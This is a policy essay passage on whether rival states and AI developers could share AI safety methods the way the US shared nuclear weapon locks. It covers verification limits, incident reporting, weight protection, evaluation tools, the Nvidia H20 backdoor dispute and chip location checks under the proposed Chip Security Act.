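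### Much of the research is already public

Shoker and colleagues observed in 2023 that companies were often willing to publish their work on safety tests and on tracing the origin of digital media. Rivals can read this published work without permission, so a policy of withholding it would achieve little. Attempts at secrecy might also fail. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies got through the security of the wartime bomb program. Ord concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even from a project guarded as tightly as Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind.

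Published research leaves out a good deal of what AI companies know about alignment. Outsiders can't tell how many methods a company keeps back, and a paper may omit the tacit knowledge that makes a method work, such as how to choose training examples or notice early that a model is learning the wrong thing.

Official disclosure can be useful even when the idea is public. When Kennedy's officials described weapon locks to the Soviets, the idea had already been published, but only they could confirm that the United States trusted it. A leading AI developer could similarly tell a rival which published safety methods it uses on its own models and which it has abandoned. That might be more useful than another paper, and it would give away less than revealing a new method.

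### Confirming that a rival uses a method

American officials never found out whether describing the locks led the Soviet Union to adopt any, and they could not see where Pakistan installed its detectors. It is even harder to confirm that a developer has adopted an AI safety method, because there may be no equipment to inspect. A developer can train copies of a model with and without the method, and an inspector could not tell the two files apart by looking at them. The developer can also change the model the day after the inspection.

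Tests of a model's behavior help only if the developer has not prepared the model for them. Bucknall and colleagues note that a model's training data can overlap with the test questions, which inflates its score. They also discuss ways to verify that a developer trained a model on a particular set of data. Such a check could confirm that the developer had used an agreed set of safety examples, but not that the training had worked.

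A rival's public AI models are easier to check than its nuclear safety devices were. Nobody in Washington could try out the lock on a Soviet weapon, but anyone can test a model that a Chinese company offers to the public, and can study it much more closely if the company publishes its weights. Outsiders can't test the models that a company or an army keeps to itself, and those may be the most dangerous.

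### Sorting methods by their distance from the model

The United States shared equipment that stayed outside a nuclear weapon far more readily than anything inside one. This suggests ordering AI methods in a similar way, by how deeply each is built into the model.

| Method | Where it applies | Closest nuclear case | What sharing could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and test procedures | To the people and organizations around the model | Two-person rule; risk reduction centers of 1987 | That a system failed, and perhaps a weakness that attackers can still use |
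| Protection of model weights | To the computers that hold the model | Guarding plutonium and uranium in Russia | The defenses of a particular company or site |
| Evaluation tools | To the model's behavior, from outside | Instruments for measuring test yields in 1988 | Ways to draw out a model's abilities |
| Training methods | To the model itself | Insensitive high explosive and one-point safety | How to build a better model |

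The United States might learn from China about incident reporting. In January 2025, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of it, according to RAND, while American officials were still discussing whether and how to do it. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss accidents that companies keep quiet. An exchange between governments could fill some of those gaps. Each side could withhold the technical details of a flaw until the developer had fixed it, to protect systems still in use.

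Model weights are harder to protect than plutonium in one important respect, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. A developer cannot discover the theft by checking its inventory, so its defenses have to stop the copy from leaving. Much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary computer security, and a recipient can install the protection without showing anyone the model, as the Russian military did with American security equipment for its warhead stores. The provider may privately hesitate to help because better protection would also keep out its own spies.

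Evaluation tools reveal more. RAND gives the example of a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, which a developer could also use to train the model to carry them out. Engineers can limit what an evaluation reveals, as they did with the recorder for the 1988 nuclear tests. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials of environments that keep the test data private, which would make it harder for a rival to train on the questions. The environment would also have to hide the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance, since those may be more valuable than the questions.

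Most alignment techniques are training methods, so the comparison with locks is weakest for the methods people usually mean when they talk about making AI safe. The United States never gave a rival its designs for insensitive high explosive or one-point safety, because both are built into the nuclear explosive. The general idea behind a training method may still be harmless to share. As Kennedy's officials did with locks, a developer could explain what kind of behavior it trains against without handing over its data or detailed instructions.

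### What Ding's theory implies for AI

Ding found that rivals could share simple safety technology with little contact between their scientists, but that complex technology required sustained cooperation and trust. Hatz points out that this finding is directly relevant to whether a PAL for AI is feasible. If the finding applies to AI, governments could exchange incident procedures now, but they would need years of joint work before their specialists could discuss the details of model training without fear of revealing too much.

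Ding told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that a chance to cooperate might open if AI became far more powerful, and that scientists on both sides should already have working channels of communication by then. When Wang asked whether unpredictable government policy would make trust difficult, Ding answered that the United States and the Soviet Union had managed to take lower-level steps to build trust during an existential struggle.

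Wang also asked whether an AI failure would be as obvious as a nuclear explosion. Ding gave the example of a military drone that enters contested waters by accident or because someone has hacked it. Both governments would want to avoid that danger, and they could prepare for it by agreeing on procedures for checking what had happened and warning each other. The example is less relevant to a model that causes harm slowly or out of sight, where the two sides might disagree for months about whether anything had gone wrong.

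American and Chinese researchers already write many AI papers together, so scientific contact is much stronger than it was between weapon designers in 1962. But most of that contact is between academics, and companies' secret methods are known mainly to their own staff. The United States had a similar problem with China's nuclear program after 1999, when it resumed work with civilian institutes but not with the people who designed warheads. Ding's advice would therefore work best if company engineers took part, which their employers and governments would have to allow.

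### Hidden controls and the H20 chip

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American AI chip designer, to explain possible "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in the H20 chip it sold to China. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts who had said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Ten days earlier China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might be able to control their products remotely.

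Nvidia denied the charge the same day. It later argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers". It cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip.

Pakistani officials feared that an American weapon lock might contain a hidden switch, and Nvidia faced the same difficulty in proving that its H20 chips did not contain one. Chinese engineers can take apart as many H20s as they like, which Pakistan could not have done with a tamper-resistant lock. But a modern AI chip has billions of transistors, and even a thorough search might miss a few with a hidden purpose.

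The American proposals gave China some reason to worry. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check where exported AI chips are, in order to catch smugglers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with a coded proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds for the round trip means that the chip is at most

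*d* = 100 × *t* kilometers

away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometers. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, would need at least 25. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up enough to make the chip look close.

The check shows roughly where a chip is, not what it is doing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says it would protect privacy and would not enable government surveillance. The bill also would not let anyone switch a chip off. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip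 sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package.

Nvidia's position has changed. In 2025 it contrasted kill switches with optional software that the customer controls. On 30 November 2026 it said that some overseas companies renting out AI computing would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies where their chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Reporting a chip's location is still very different from disabling it.

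Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced chips and make each chip verify its license before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). If the American government issued the licenses, each chip would contain something close to a PAL whose code the government held.

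The H20 dispute is a warning about sharing finished hardware or software, but it matters less for methods a rival can build from a description. The dispute could still obstruct AI agreements, because some proposals for verifying them depend on devices in data centers. A Chinese official who suspects that American chips contain hidden controls will suspect the same of an American monitoring device. Bucknall and colleagues mention designs that do not depend on the details of the chip they monitor. Both countries could inspect or build such a device, as American and Russian engineers did with equipment for checking warheads.

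### Where sharing is easier for AI

The law allows more sharing of AI alignment methods than it did of nuclear safety technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not cover AI methods and, unlike nuclear weapon designs, they are not automatically secret under American law from the moment someone thinks of them. Export controls can still apply to particular software, so researchers have to check before sharing it.

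American and Russian AI researchers can also test a safety method on the same openly published model and compare every detail of the results. The two countries' warhead designers had no warhead that neither side needed to protect, so they had to discuss dismantling in general terms. What researchers learn from an open model may not hold for the most advanced secret models, but they can begin without either side exposing its own.

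AI alignment techniques are much simpler to deliver than nuclear safety devices. The safety kits for Russian warhead trains took more than three years to design, ship and install. One AI developer can send another a program or a set of instructions in seconds, and correct it just as quickly when someone finds a mistake.

Recipients may also be more willing to use alignment techniques than nuclear safety devices. American commanders resisted locks on nuclear weapons for years because the locks did not help them fight. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, so a company has a reason to adopt the method without government pressure. This commercial value makes Washington reluctant to share such a method, but it also makes a Chinese developer more likely to use it.
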